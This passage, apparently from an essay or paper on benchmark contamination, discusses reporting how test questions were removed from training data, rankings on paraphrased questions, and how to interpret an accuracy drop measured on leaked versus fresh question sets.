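Some of this is already standard advice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to report how they removed test questions from their training data. Xiao and Cheng want leaderboards to add a ranking based on paraphrased questions, with confidence intervals. For the 47 public models they examined, this ranking was almost identical to the existing one, so a test can exaggerate every model's ability and still put the models in roughly the right order. An evaluator who only needs to choose between models may not need a new format.

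For the example at the start of this section, researchers might report: "Prefix notation lowered accuracy from 72% to 60% on 400 leaked questions and from 60% to 50% on 400 fresh ones. Misreading can explain both drops, and we found no sign that the notation reduced recall." If they had tested only the leaked questions, they could have presented the drop as proof that the benchmark was contaminated.
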